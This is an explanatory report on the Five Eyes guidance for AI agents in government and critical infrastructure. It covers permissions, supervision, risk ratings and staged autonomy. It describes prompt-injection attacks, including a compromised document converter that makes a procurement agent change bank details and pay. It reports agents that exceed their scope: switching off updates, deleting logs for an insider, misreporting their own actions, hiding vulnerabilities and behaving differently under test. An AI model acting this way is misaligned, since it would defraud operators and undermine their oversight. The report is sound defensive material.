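# Governing AI agents in critical infrastructure and government systems

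## What AI agents are and what changes when they run public systems

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through software tools to reach a goal. Most current agents use a large language model (LLM), which developers train on huge amounts of text to follow written instructions and reply with text or code. A person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, which might include searching a database, filling in a form, sending an email or changing a setting on a server. Government agencies and companies that run essential services have begun to use agents.

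There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts self-driving cars as agents because they collect data, evaluate it and act on it. *Governing with agentic AI*, by a working group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "agentic AI" mainly for several agents that divide a long task among themselves. The most practical definition for anyone running an agent is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners) published on 1 May 2026. It defines an agent by its components: a model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow, plus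 the permissions that determine what the tools may access. An organisation can inspect or restrict each of these separately, which is harder to do with a quality like "autonomy".

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a water utility gives an agent the goal of replacing a failed pressure sensor at a pumping station. The agent's model only produces text. Ordinary software sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and any notes in memory from earlier work. The model replies with a request to search the utility's equipment register for the sensor's part number. The software checks that the agent's account has permission to read the register, runs the search and sends the result back to the model.

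Once the model has the part number, it requests a search of a supplier's catalogue. The supplier has none in stock, so the agent revises its plan and, without being told to, tries a second supplier. It fills in a purchase order, submits it, writes the order number into the maintenance log and stops once the supplier has confirmed a delivery date. This loop of acting, reading the result and choosing again separates an agent from a chatbot, which would have given the maintenance manager the part number and left the ordering to her. GAO makes the same distinction with an example from a shop's customer service, where a generative AI system can answer a question about an order, while an agent can process the return.

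Automation is not new in critical systems. For decades, controllers in pumping stations have started a pump when the water in a tank drops below one level and stopped it when the water rises to another. An engineer wrote that rule, and other engineers can read it and test it on either side of each threshold, because the same reading produces the same response. But a fixed rule covers only what its author foresaw. For example, a stock system that reorders sensors automatically will just report an error when the supplier has run out.

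Because an AI agent can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, nobody can list in advance everything it might do. This also makes it harder to work out afterwards why it acted as it did. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that administrators can trace an odd result from a traditional database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

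### Access, supervision and responsibility

The water utility is critical infrastructure, meaning a system whose failure would endanger safety, the economy or basic services. Power, transport and communications are also critical infrastructure. Organisations that run these systems use two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, payroll and the equipment register. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The agent that orders a sensor works entirely in IT. If the utility also lets the agent restart the pump after the repair, the agent is working in OT too, and a mistake can flood a basement or leave a district without water.

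The damage an agent can do therefore depends heavily on its permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, a user or agent gets only the access its current task needs, and only until the task is done. The purchasing agent could read the register and place orders with approved suppliers up to a set sum, and would lose that access when the job was done. Organisations often grant more access than this at the design stage. One example in the Five Eyes guidance is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

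Excessive access is more dangerous for agents than for most software because outsiders can redirect them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. The attack works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with nothing that reliably separates them. A supplier's web page could contain an instruction for purchasing agents to order fifty sensors. The Five Eyes guidance describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Least privilege limits what a deceived agent can do, though it doesn't prevent the deception.

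An agent can act out of scope, meaning outside the task or limits its operator set, even without an attacker. In another of the guidance's examples, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they force a restart.

Supervision comes in two main forms. Under human approval, a person must agree before the agent carries out a given action, such as submitting the purchase order. Under human monitoring, a person watches the agent and can stop it but does not approve each action. US agencies report that they supervise agents more tightly when the data is more sensitive. *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (GovExec, 2026) describes a March 2026 survey of more than 200 government technology executives, in which 79% said that their agencies required approval of every action involving national security, critical infrastructure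 or emergency response data. For low-risk and moderate-risk data, more than 90% favoured periodic check-ins, which are looser than monitoring because nobody has to be watching when something goes wrong. Only 29% had written procedures for a "kill switch", although monitoring can prevent harm only if there is some way to halt the agent.

The right choice between the two depends partly on reversibility, meaning how fully and quickly someone can undo an action's effects. The utility can cancel an order for sensors, but it cannot recall a confidential contract that the agent has emailed to a stranger. An operator can also use graduated autonomy, which means starting with close supervision and narrow access and relaxing both in steps, each conditional on evidence from the previous one.

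Responsibility for all this is usually spread over several organisations. The developer builds the agent, the vendor sells it, and the operator is the agency or company that runs it in its own systems. One firm can be both developer and vendor. The operator knows the task and grants the permissions, but may know little about how the product works inside. This is normal in the US government. Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the AI uses, of all kinds, that agencies had fully deployed and for which they disclosed who did the development. Some officials interviewed for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. In the March survey, only 44% of respondents said that their agencies' contracts with AI vendors included clauses on liability or responsibility.

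### Why a failure costs more here

If an AI agent at an online shop loses an order, the customer can complain and buy elsewhere next time. People cannot switch to another tax authority, and hardly any household can choose its water company. The threat of losing customers, which pushes private businesses to find and fix their errors, is therefore weak or absent for these services. People who are treated wrongly by a public system depend on that system, or on an appeal against it, to put things right.

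Failures can also spread from one system to another. Water pumps, mobile phone masts and card payments all need electricity, and emergency services need the phone network. An agent that trips the wrong breaker can cause harm in organisations that never bought an agent and do not know one was involved. Errors can spread between agents too, when one agent's false output becomes another's input.

Governments also have legal power. According to the OECD's essay, they control access to benefits, licences, emergency services and justice. A wrong action by a government's AI agent can stop a family's income or take away someone's permission to work, and unlike a shop's bad recommendation, it has the force of law until somebody reverses it.

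All this applies to particular tasks more than to whole institutions. An agent that books meeting rooms for a ministry carries no more risk than one that books them for a bank, provided it can do nothing else. Similarly, an agent that drafts job advertisements for a power company is an office tool. An agent with an ordinary task becomes a concern when its permissions go beyond that task.

### How reliable agents are

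Evaluators often express an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the agent completes half the time. A 50% success rate is too low for a public system, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours and is equally likely to go wrong at any point. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 to the power of *t*/8. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of about two and a half hours, 95% on tasks of about 35 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about seven minutes. Real agents do not fail so evenly, since they always fail at some kinds of task and almost never at others, so an operator has to measure how quickly the horizon shrinks on its own tasks. Published scores are a rough guide at best. In September 2025 GAO cited a study in which the best agent completed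 about 30% of software development tasks unaided, but agents have improved so quickly since then that the figure is largely out of date.

An agent that succeeds 50% of the time can still be very useful when a person checks its work and discards the failures, as a programmer does with draft code. It is much less useful when each attempt changes a live system. Test results may also overstate how well an agent performs, because LLM-based agents sometimes behave differently during an evaluation, a problem the Five Eyes guidance raises.

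Evidence from everyday use is cruder. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 65% of enterprises had had at least one incident involving an agent, with consequences including exposed data and disrupted operations, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* This shows that incidents are common among companies, but without a rate per task, the figure can't be used to compare agents with the staff or software they replace.

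### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

The best official record is the US government's inventory of AI uses, but it is poorly suited to counting agents. The 2025 edition, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI of every kind. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 105% in a year, while Brookings reports 69%. Both use the same 2025 total, but Global Government Forum gives 1,757 uses for the year before, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Part of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman said the agency had made no major change in its actual use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. By Brookings' count, nearly 60% of the uses for which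 agencies gave a stage of development were still pilots or earlier.

Reporting rules can also miss agents. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may report some widespread uses of AI as a group, unless the use is "high-impact". The widespread uses it lists include generating code, managing help desk tickets, booking travel and managing security controls, and an organisation might well buy an agent for any of these jobs. The form has a field for the type of AI but none for what a system has permission to change. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report.

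GovExec reported that in the March 2026 survey, 53% of respondents said their agencies were exploring agents or planning pilots, and 15% said they were implementing agents or had already done so. In a survey of 100 federal IT decision-makers by MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, and the consulting firm ICF, 45% reported using agents in at least one working process, but only 10% considered them operationally relevant to their organisations today. Workday's *New Research* puts broad use across departments at 13%, apparently based on the June 2026 survey of 200 federal technology managers behind Market Connections' *From Experimentation to Execution* (2026). Together, these results suggest that many agencies have an agent somewhere but few depend on one. However, the samples are small (with 100 respondents, chance alone can move a result by ten points either way), and companies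 with products or services to sell were involved in all of the surveys. ServiceNow paid for the March survey and Workday for the June one.

The highest adoption figure comes from a vendor's marketing. Salesforce's *The Rise of the Agentic Government* reports that 82% of US government organisations surveyed have "already adopted AI agents". The research firm IDC surveyed 118 people for it across federal, state and local government, and 97.5% of them led decisions on AI adoption and investment or belonged to the team that did. The sample therefore probably underrepresents organisations with no interest in AI.

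ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) lists agents that help Food and Drug Administration staff with tasks from managing meetings to reviewing products before they reach the market, and others that help collect patients' information at a Department of Veterans Affairs contact centre. The Internal Revenue Service uses Salesforce's agents to process requests in three of its offices. A Salesforce executive has said the agents will not pay out funds or make final decisions, but this is the vendor's assurance rather than an audit finding.

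There is even less data on agent use by power companies, water utilities and other infrastructure operators, because the federal surveys and the inventory do not cover them. The Five Eyes guidance states that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" but gives no figure. Growth in government may also pause for reasons unrelated to safety. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, expects federal use of AI to slow for eight to ten months as suppliers' introductory discounts run out, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

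## The Five Eyes guidance on whether and where to use an agent

### Who wrote it and what force it has

The six agencies behind the Five Eyes guidance are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. The Australian agency led the work, according to the research firm Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*. This was the Five Eyes partners' first joint guide on agents. They had published joint guides to building AI systems securely in 2023 and to deploying them in 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

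The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and marked each chapter for developers, vendors or operators. A public agency that buys an agent will mostly need the chapters on deploying and operating it. The chapters on design and development can supply questions for the vendor, such as whether each agent has its own identity and keys. The guidance covers IT environments and refers readers to separate CISA principles for AI in operational technology. It covers attacks on agents and misbehaviour by agents, but has little on whether an agent's decisions are fair or lawful.

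The guidance is not binding. In their disclaimer, the agencies call the material general, tell readers not to treat it as legal advice and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary for companies by another law firm, Mayer Brown, notes in its full text on Mondaq that the guidance may still influence regulators' expectations and industry standards. Crowell & Moring describe one way this could happen. The US Defense Department plans mandatory cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, and Congress has told it to draw them from existing reference documents as far as feasible, so the advice could become a term in suppliers' contracts. An operator that departs from the guidance today breaks no rule, but may have to explain the decision after an incident.

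The text has changed little since May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published the web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July and modified it on 10 September. Its introduction limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks in exactly the same words as the May text, so an operator deciding whether to deploy would get the same answer from either. Its table of contents lists the same five categories of risk. The May text advises adopting agents "with security in mind", while the Canadian edition says "cautiously". The Canadian edition also defines agents as relying on an LLM, whereas the May definition allows for other AI models.

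### Whether to use an agent at all

The agencies want organisations to consider other solutions before giving a repetitive task to an agent, and these include reducing or eliminating the process. Suppose a ministry wants an agent to copy figures from regional offices' monthly reports into a spreadsheet. If nobody has opened the spreadsheet for a year, the ministry can stop asking for the reports. If the spreadsheet is used, the offices could enter the figures in a web form that saves them directly to a database. Engineers can test such a form fully, and instructions hidden in a report can't redirect it. An agent starts to make sense when the reports arrive in too many formats for fixed rules to handle.

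The UK centre similarly asks organisations to consider whether they really need AI or could use a lower-risk solution, according to the technology news site DIGIT. It regards an agent as not ready if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which is for federal employees, says departments should consider an agent only when they have defined the intended outcomes, set explicit limits on its decisions and named who is accountable, and when they can test and monitor the agent's risks throughout its life.

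Two limits apply to any agent that passes these tests. Organisations should never grant it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and they should use it only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An operator can easily meet one limit and break the other, for instance by giving an administrator's account to an agent that books meeting rooms.

### How agents cause harm

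The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Four of them (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure) cover how harm happens. The fifth, accountability, covers the difficulty of tracing a harmful action to its cause.

Privilege risks come from the permissions an agent holds. An agent can gain too much access because somebody configured it wrongly, granted a broad permission to save time or gave it a role that carries other rights. If one agent trusts whatever a second agent tells it, anyone who takes over the second can also steer the first. Stolen identities make these risks worse. Agents identify themselves to other software with secret keys, which some organisations share among several agents or leave unchanged for long periods. Anyone who steals a key looks like the real agent to every system that checks it, and monitoring software trained on normal activity may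 not detect the intruder for a long time.

Design and configuration risks arise from choices people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its access. The system checks permissions only once, at startup, and stores the result. An attacker who later takes over the component can keep using the stored permission, even for account changes that should need a fresh check each time. Because the agent is poorly isolated from other agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

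Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something that its permissions allow but its operator did not want. The agent may have found a loophole in its goal, as with the server agent that switches off security updates to avoid restarts. It may also comply with the wrong person. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to files anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need, even though the insider is outside the IT group with authority over those logs. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have given false information about their actions or concealed vulnerabilities they had found. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its work, and the agencies recommend checking it against system logs.

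Structural risks appear when several agents and tools depend on one another. In the agencies' scenario, one agent plans the work, another retrieves information and a third carries out the steps. A small flaw in their coordination makes them plan the same job repeatedly, until the extra traffic strains the system and parts of it fail. An agent fills the gap with invented output, and the next agent accepts it as true. One of them then selects a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies note that they pick persuasively described tools more often. Attackers can exploit this, and can also publish a tool under a name close to a legitimate one. Testing each agent separately could miss these problems.

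The categories overlap a good deal. The agencies list the patching agent under behaviour, but the simplest remedy is to remove its permission to alter logs, so that it cannot alter them however it interprets the request. Restricting permissions would similarly address many of the other examples, and operators can do this even though they usually cannot retrain a model they have bought.

### The procurement agent

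The guidance illustrates most of this with a single example of a hypothetical attack.

An organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. It reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. For a while this works well, and other agents begin to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. One might, for example, prepare budget forecasts from the orders the procurement agent has placed.

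The agent also uses some minor tools. The agencies do not specify which tool the attacker compromises, but it could be one that converts supplier documents into plain text. The agent reads whatever the converter returns, so an attacker who controls the converter can send the agent instructions. This risk is easy to miss because the converter itself cannot make payments. Along with the text of an invoice, the converter could return an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details and pay at once. If the agent follows it, the request to the finance system comes from the agent's own account. The finance system confirms that this account may change bank details and approve payments, then pays.

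Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets a trusted party to use its authority for them. The attacker doesn't need to break into the finance system or steal a password. In the agencies' scenario, the attacker can modify contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

The attack then looks like normal activity in the logs, which show the procurement agent using valid credentials to approve a payment to a supplier on file. An auditor looking for an intruder's account will not find one. Other agents that trust the procurement agent may also have copied the false payment into their own records, so several systems appear to confirm it.

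An operator could have stopped this at several points, and the agencies recommend a measure for each. The operator could have restricted the agent to approved and regularly verified tools, or checked its authority at every request. It could have split the work so that an agent that reads documents cannot act on the finance system. It could also have required a person to approve the payment. Logs of which tool the agent used and what the tool returned would at least have led investigators to the converter. A filter for malicious instructions works only if it recognises this one among thousands of ordinary invoices, whereas denying the agent access to payments prevents the payment even if nobody notices the instruction.

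### Rating the agent's actions one by one

"Procurement" covers work of very different kinds. The agencies advise operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly, but they publish no scale and no worked ratings. Applied to four things the procurement agent does, their criteria give roughly this result:

| Action | Impact if it goes wrong | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Suitable for the agent alone? |
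|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a contract | Low, unless the agent can also send the text outside | Moderate: it may misread a clause | A person can correct a misreading; nobody can undo a leak | Yes, if the contract is not confidential and the agent cannot send it anywhere |
| Draft an order | Low: the supplier sees nothing until someone sends it | Moderate: wrong quantities or part numbers | Complete: delete the draft | Yes |
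| Change a supplier's bank details | High: later payments go to the new account | Low by accident, much higher under attack | Complete for the record, poor for money already sent | No |
| Approve a payment | Rises with the amount | Low by accident, much higher under attack | Poor once the money has left | No |

The agent may draft the order but not change the bank details. Drafting is more error-prone, but its errors do less harm. In an invented example, an agent drafts 2,000 orders a year and gets 5% of them wrong, so a buyer spends a little over eight hours correcting 100 drafts at five minutes each. If the agent changes bank details 2,000 times with an error rate of 0.1%, fifty times lower, it makes only two errors. But if each sends a $40,000 payment to a stranger, the organisation could lose $80,000.

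Likelihood is also the hardest of the three criteria to estimate. A test can measure how often the agent misreads an ordinary invoice, but not how often an attacker will try to deceive it, and a competent attacker will wait for a large payment. The agencies consider current evaluation methods too fragile for reliable validation, because results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. An operator knows much more about impact and reversibility, because its finance department can tell it how large the payments are and whether the bank can recall them. Until the tests improve, it makes sense to judge each action by those two criteria, even when the measured error rate is low.

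The Government of Canada has a similar rule. Its guide requires a person to review any action that alters a system's state, such as sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating a record, unless the action is both "demonstrably low" in expected impact and "trivially reversible". Likelihood is not part of the test. The guide also recommends giving agents read-only access by default and adding the power to act only for the step that needs it. An agent could then read and draft without a review at every step, but a person would have to review changes to bank details and payments.

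Rating actions separately can miss those that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read a confidential contract can leak it if it can also send email. Many finance departments confirm new bank details by phoning the supplier on the number they have on file, so an agent that can change phone numbers can defeat that check without touching a bank account, even though correcting a phone number looks low-impact and easy to remedy. The agencies warn that agents may chain actions in unexpected sequences, and an operator can allow for this by rating the whole set of permissions as an attacker would use it.

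### What counts as low-risk

The guidance opens with the statement that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. A few paragraphs later it restricts them to low-risk tasks. The two statements are compatible in principle, since the first describes what organisations do and the second what they should do, and critical organisations have plenty of ordinary office work. But some agents already in use presumably do more than low-risk tasks, and the agencies do not tell operators whether to withdraw them.

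The guidance also does not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". If "low-risk" applies to whole tasks, the procurement agent's work probably does not qualify, since the Government of Canada lists procurement among high-impact contexts, along with grants and regulatory activity. The organisation would then not use an agent at all. If "low-risk" applies to single actions, the agent may read and draft while people do the rest. "Non-sensitive" is stricter still. Many contracts contain confidential prices, so on a literal reading the agent could not even open them.

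The agencies also leave unclear whether organisations should limit agents to low-risk tasks permanently or only at first. According to the introduction, organisations "should only use" agents for low-risk tasks, but according to the conclusion they should deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" such tasks. Some of the detailed recommendations, such as human approval for "high stakes actions" and separate domains for "high-risk agents", would be of little use to an organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks.

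Readers of the guidance disagree in the same way. Crowell & Moring describe incremental adoption that begins with low-risk tasks, and Mayer Brown's text on Mondaq also describes "starting with" them. The trade publication ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* interprets the advice as meaning that businesses should use agents only where strictly necessary. The agencies' own summaries also differ. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's web page (2026) advises "limiting them to low-risk tasks", and a UK blog post republished by New Business describes using agents "only for low-risk tasks". CISA's announcement (2026) omits the low-risk rule and mentions limits on access instead.

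The conclusion suggests how the two versions might fit together. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". On this reading, the rule is a temporary limit that operators can relax as the evidence improves, following the advice on phased deployment. This is probably the most sensible interpretation, but the agencies do not say how to tell when the practices, methods and standards are mature.

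In August 2026 the UK centre published further advice. According to *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, it told organisations to consider the agent's level of autonomy and their own appetite for risk when choosing controls. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the advice also called for organisations to assess how much autonomy a system needs and to have an emergency shutdown. *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* (Cunningham, 2026), from the security company Darktrace, notes that the centre presented the advice as interim, when organisations were already putting agents into live systems. Letting controls depend on risk appetite is more practical than setting an undefined limit, but it also lets an organisation with a large appetite for risk approve almost anything.

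An operator that wants to follow the May rule therefore has to write its own definition. A workable one would combine the agencies' criteria with the Canadian threshold and count a task as low-risk if everything the agent *can* do without approval has a demonstrably low impact and is trivially reversible. The definition has to cover more than the actions the task requires because anyone who takes over the agent can use all of its permissions. By this test, the procurement agent in the example was not doing low-risk work even when it only read contracts.

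### What the rule costs

Under a strict limit, organisations would forgo whatever agents could have done beyond it. Xage, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the matter, makes the bluntest version of this objection. In *Before AI Agents Capture the Keys to the Enterprise*, it expects organisations to adopt agents regardless because the potential value is "too large to ignore". Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, more mildly suggest weighing the recommendations against other business priorities, the pace of innovation and the organisation's own tolerance for risk. This is reasonable for a company, since its owners bear much of the loss if it judges badly. It is less suitable for a benefits office or a water utility, where much of the loss would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

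The law firm Crowell & Moring draws a different lesson from the pace of adoption, and recommends that companies start with a central inventory of their agents. It cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years, while only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for theirs. The forecast may well be wrong by a wide margin, but if it is even roughly right, many companies will struggle to list their agents, let alone check what each one can do.

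The Government of Canada warns its departments against "underuse" of AI agents as well as misuse. Its guide lists tasks on which agents could save considerable time, such as checking whether applications are complete, retrieving the relevant files and passing unclear cases to a person. People wait for the results of this work, so a department that rules out agents still harms them if its backlog grows. The guide says agents are most valuable for tasks that are repeatable, time-consuming and verifiable, with final decisions left to public servants.

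An organisation may keep much of an agent's value under the rule if the rule applies to actions and not to whole tasks. For example, a buyer might spend 45 minutes on a purchase reading, comparing and drafting, then five minutes checking bank details and approving the payment. If an agent does the first part and the buyer spends ten minutes checking its draft, the buyer's time falls from 50 minutes to 15, a saving of 70%, and the agent never handles any money. The saving shrinks if the draft takes nearly as long to check as to write. The arrangement also becomes unsafe if the buyer stops checking, and the Canadian guide warns that busy staff may come to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions.

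The agencies argue for caution partly because organisations do not yet have the means to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. Tests are unreliable, security tools and standards are immature, and catalogues of known attacks concentrate on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. Controls designed for human staff do not always work for agents. The UK centre adds that agents can act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An operator can't easily learn from small mistakes because it may not see them. This is a good reason to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, as the agencies do, but it would become weaker if tests and monitoring improved.

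The rule is hardest to defend where the benefit depends on acting quickly inside an important system. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has also published *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*, which promotes AI for detecting threats and for faster response to attacks and recovery from them. Some of this AI does not act by itself, but an agent that disconnects a compromised server needs access to critical systems, and an emergency service may depend on that server. A person could approve each disconnection, but this would lose some of the speed that was the reason for using an agent.

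## The Five Eyes guidance on widening autonomy in stages

If the low-risk rule is a temporary limit, an operator needs a way to decide when to relax it. The Five Eyes guidance recommends progressive deployment, in which the operator increases an agent's autonomy in stages and evaluates the agent continuously to decide whether to move to the next stage or return to the previous one. The aim is to limit the risk until the people who run and use the agent understand its limitations. The passage has only two sentences and three recommendations, so most of the detail has to come from other parts of the document.

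The agencies mention sandboxes (closed test environments), restricted interfaces to live systems and "progressively increasing access and autonomy". They do not number the stages, but these terms suggest a sandbox first, then restricted access, then wider access. The water utility's purchasing agent could go through all three. In the sandbox, it works with a copy of the equipment register and invented suppliers, so an order for 500 sensors costs nothing. With restricted access, it reads the real register and drafts real orders, which a buyer checks and sends. With wider access, it sends orders itself, but only to approved suppliers and only up to $500 per order.

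Access and autonomy can widen separately. When the agent leaves the sandbox, it gains access to real data but no power to spend money. Changing one thing at a time makes sense because the operator then knows what to undo if failures increase. The agent must have no part in deciding these changes. The agencies want developers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk tasks cannot move on to riskier ones by itself, and they recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

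### The controls behind each stage

The sandbox depends on isolation, which is easy to get wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in cyber security tests built by the same outside partner. According to its test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet. An operator should therefore check from inside the sandbox that connections to live systems fail, and repeat the check after any change to the network. It should also remove any working passwords copied over with the data. The agencies recommend testing the procedures for containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and the sandbox is the easiest place to do this.

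Once the agent has limited access to live systems, the operator needs to know which agent is making each request and whether that agent is allowed to make it. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Systems refuse any agent or key not on the register, and staff periodically compare the register with the agents actually running. If the purchasing agent shared an account with the buyers, the logs would not show who placed an order, and nobody could cut off the agent without also locking out the buyers.

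The agent's credentials should expire when the job is complete. An attacker has much less time to use a stolen credential that lasts 15 minutes than one that lasts a year. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials only when they are needed.

The Five Eyes guidance also recommends checking authorisation at every request through a central service. When the purchasing agent tries to send an order, the ordering system passes the agent's identity and the order details to this service, which applies the current rules and allows or refuses the request. If the operator withdraws the agent's power to send orders at 10:00, an order at 10:01 fails. If the permission were instead stored at startup, the agent could keep ordering until somebody restarted it. Operators therefore need this control to move an agent back a stage quickly. Because the check takes place outside the model,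 a deceptive message to the agent cannot change the rules. But the check cannot stop a deceived agent from misusing the powers it has, such as by ordering $499 of useless parts.

When an agent has wider access, staff no longer see each action before it happens, so they rely more on records. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. Separate software has to record the agent's actions as its requests pass through. This produces a lot of text, much of it repetitive, so the operator also has to decide which events a person should review.

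An agent with fail-safe defaults stops and refers the matter to a person when it is uncertain. Stopping is safe only if somebody takes over the work. The agent must also recognise its uncertainty, and language models can be confidently wrong. The operator therefore also needs limits that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as a maximum number of orders an hour. The agencies recommend such limits and rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the purchasing agent could lose the power to send orders but continue drafting them.

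"Rollback" here can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent, returning the agent to an earlier stage of autonomy, or undoing what the agent did. The first two don't reverse orders the agent has already sent. Restoring an earlier version may be impossible if a vendor hosts the model and has withdrawn the old one, so an operator should settle access to earlier versions in the contract before it needs one.

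### How many clean runs a step would take

The agencies want continuous evaluation to determine when to expand an agent's scope, but they don't specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate. An operator can calculate a minimum number of trials with standard statistics. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the guidance.

If an agent has the same probability *p* of failing on every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n*, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

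After 300 clean runs, the operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If each run is one action and the agent carries out 1,000 actions a day, this still allows ten failures a day. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the number required by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Failures still possible at 1,000 actions a day |
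|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 1 every ten days |

The bound is not an estimate of how often the agent fails. An agent with 300 clean runs might never fail, but one that fails on average once in every 100 runs has about a 5% chance of producing the same record. The operator cannot tell the two apart from this record alone.

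The choice of row depends on how much harm each failure does and how easily someone can undo it. Ten wrong drafts a day would be a nuisance to a buyer, but wrongly stopping ten benefit payments a day would be a scandal. Task length also matters. If each action has a 1% chance of failing, about 18% of 20-action tasks will contain at least one failure.

Large trials take a lot of work because someone has to confirm that each run was clean. At two minutes a run, checking 30,000 runs takes 1,000 hours. Some actions are also too rare for large live trials. If an action comes up ten times a week, collecting 30,000 live examples would take nearly 58 years. A sandbox can generate more examples, but they are only useful to the extent that they resemble real cases. For actions that are both rare and serious, counting successes will probably never justify letting the agent act alone.

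### What can make the bound too optimistic

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent. If an operator tests an agent on 30 invoices, ten times each, and each invoice either always causes an error or never does, only 30 of the 300 runs are independent. If all 300 runs are clean, the bound on the error rate is therefore about 10%, not 1%. Repeating a case is still useful because an agent may act differently when it receives the same instructions twice, but it cannot replace testing a variety of cases.

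The rule also works only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean runs support a bound of 2% on the failure rate. The operator also has to set the number of runs in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure, an agent with a constant 1% failure rate will eventually complete 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average.

Live work must also resemble the trial for the results to apply. Attackers make it differ by looking for a kind of message that the agent handles badly and sending it repeatedly.

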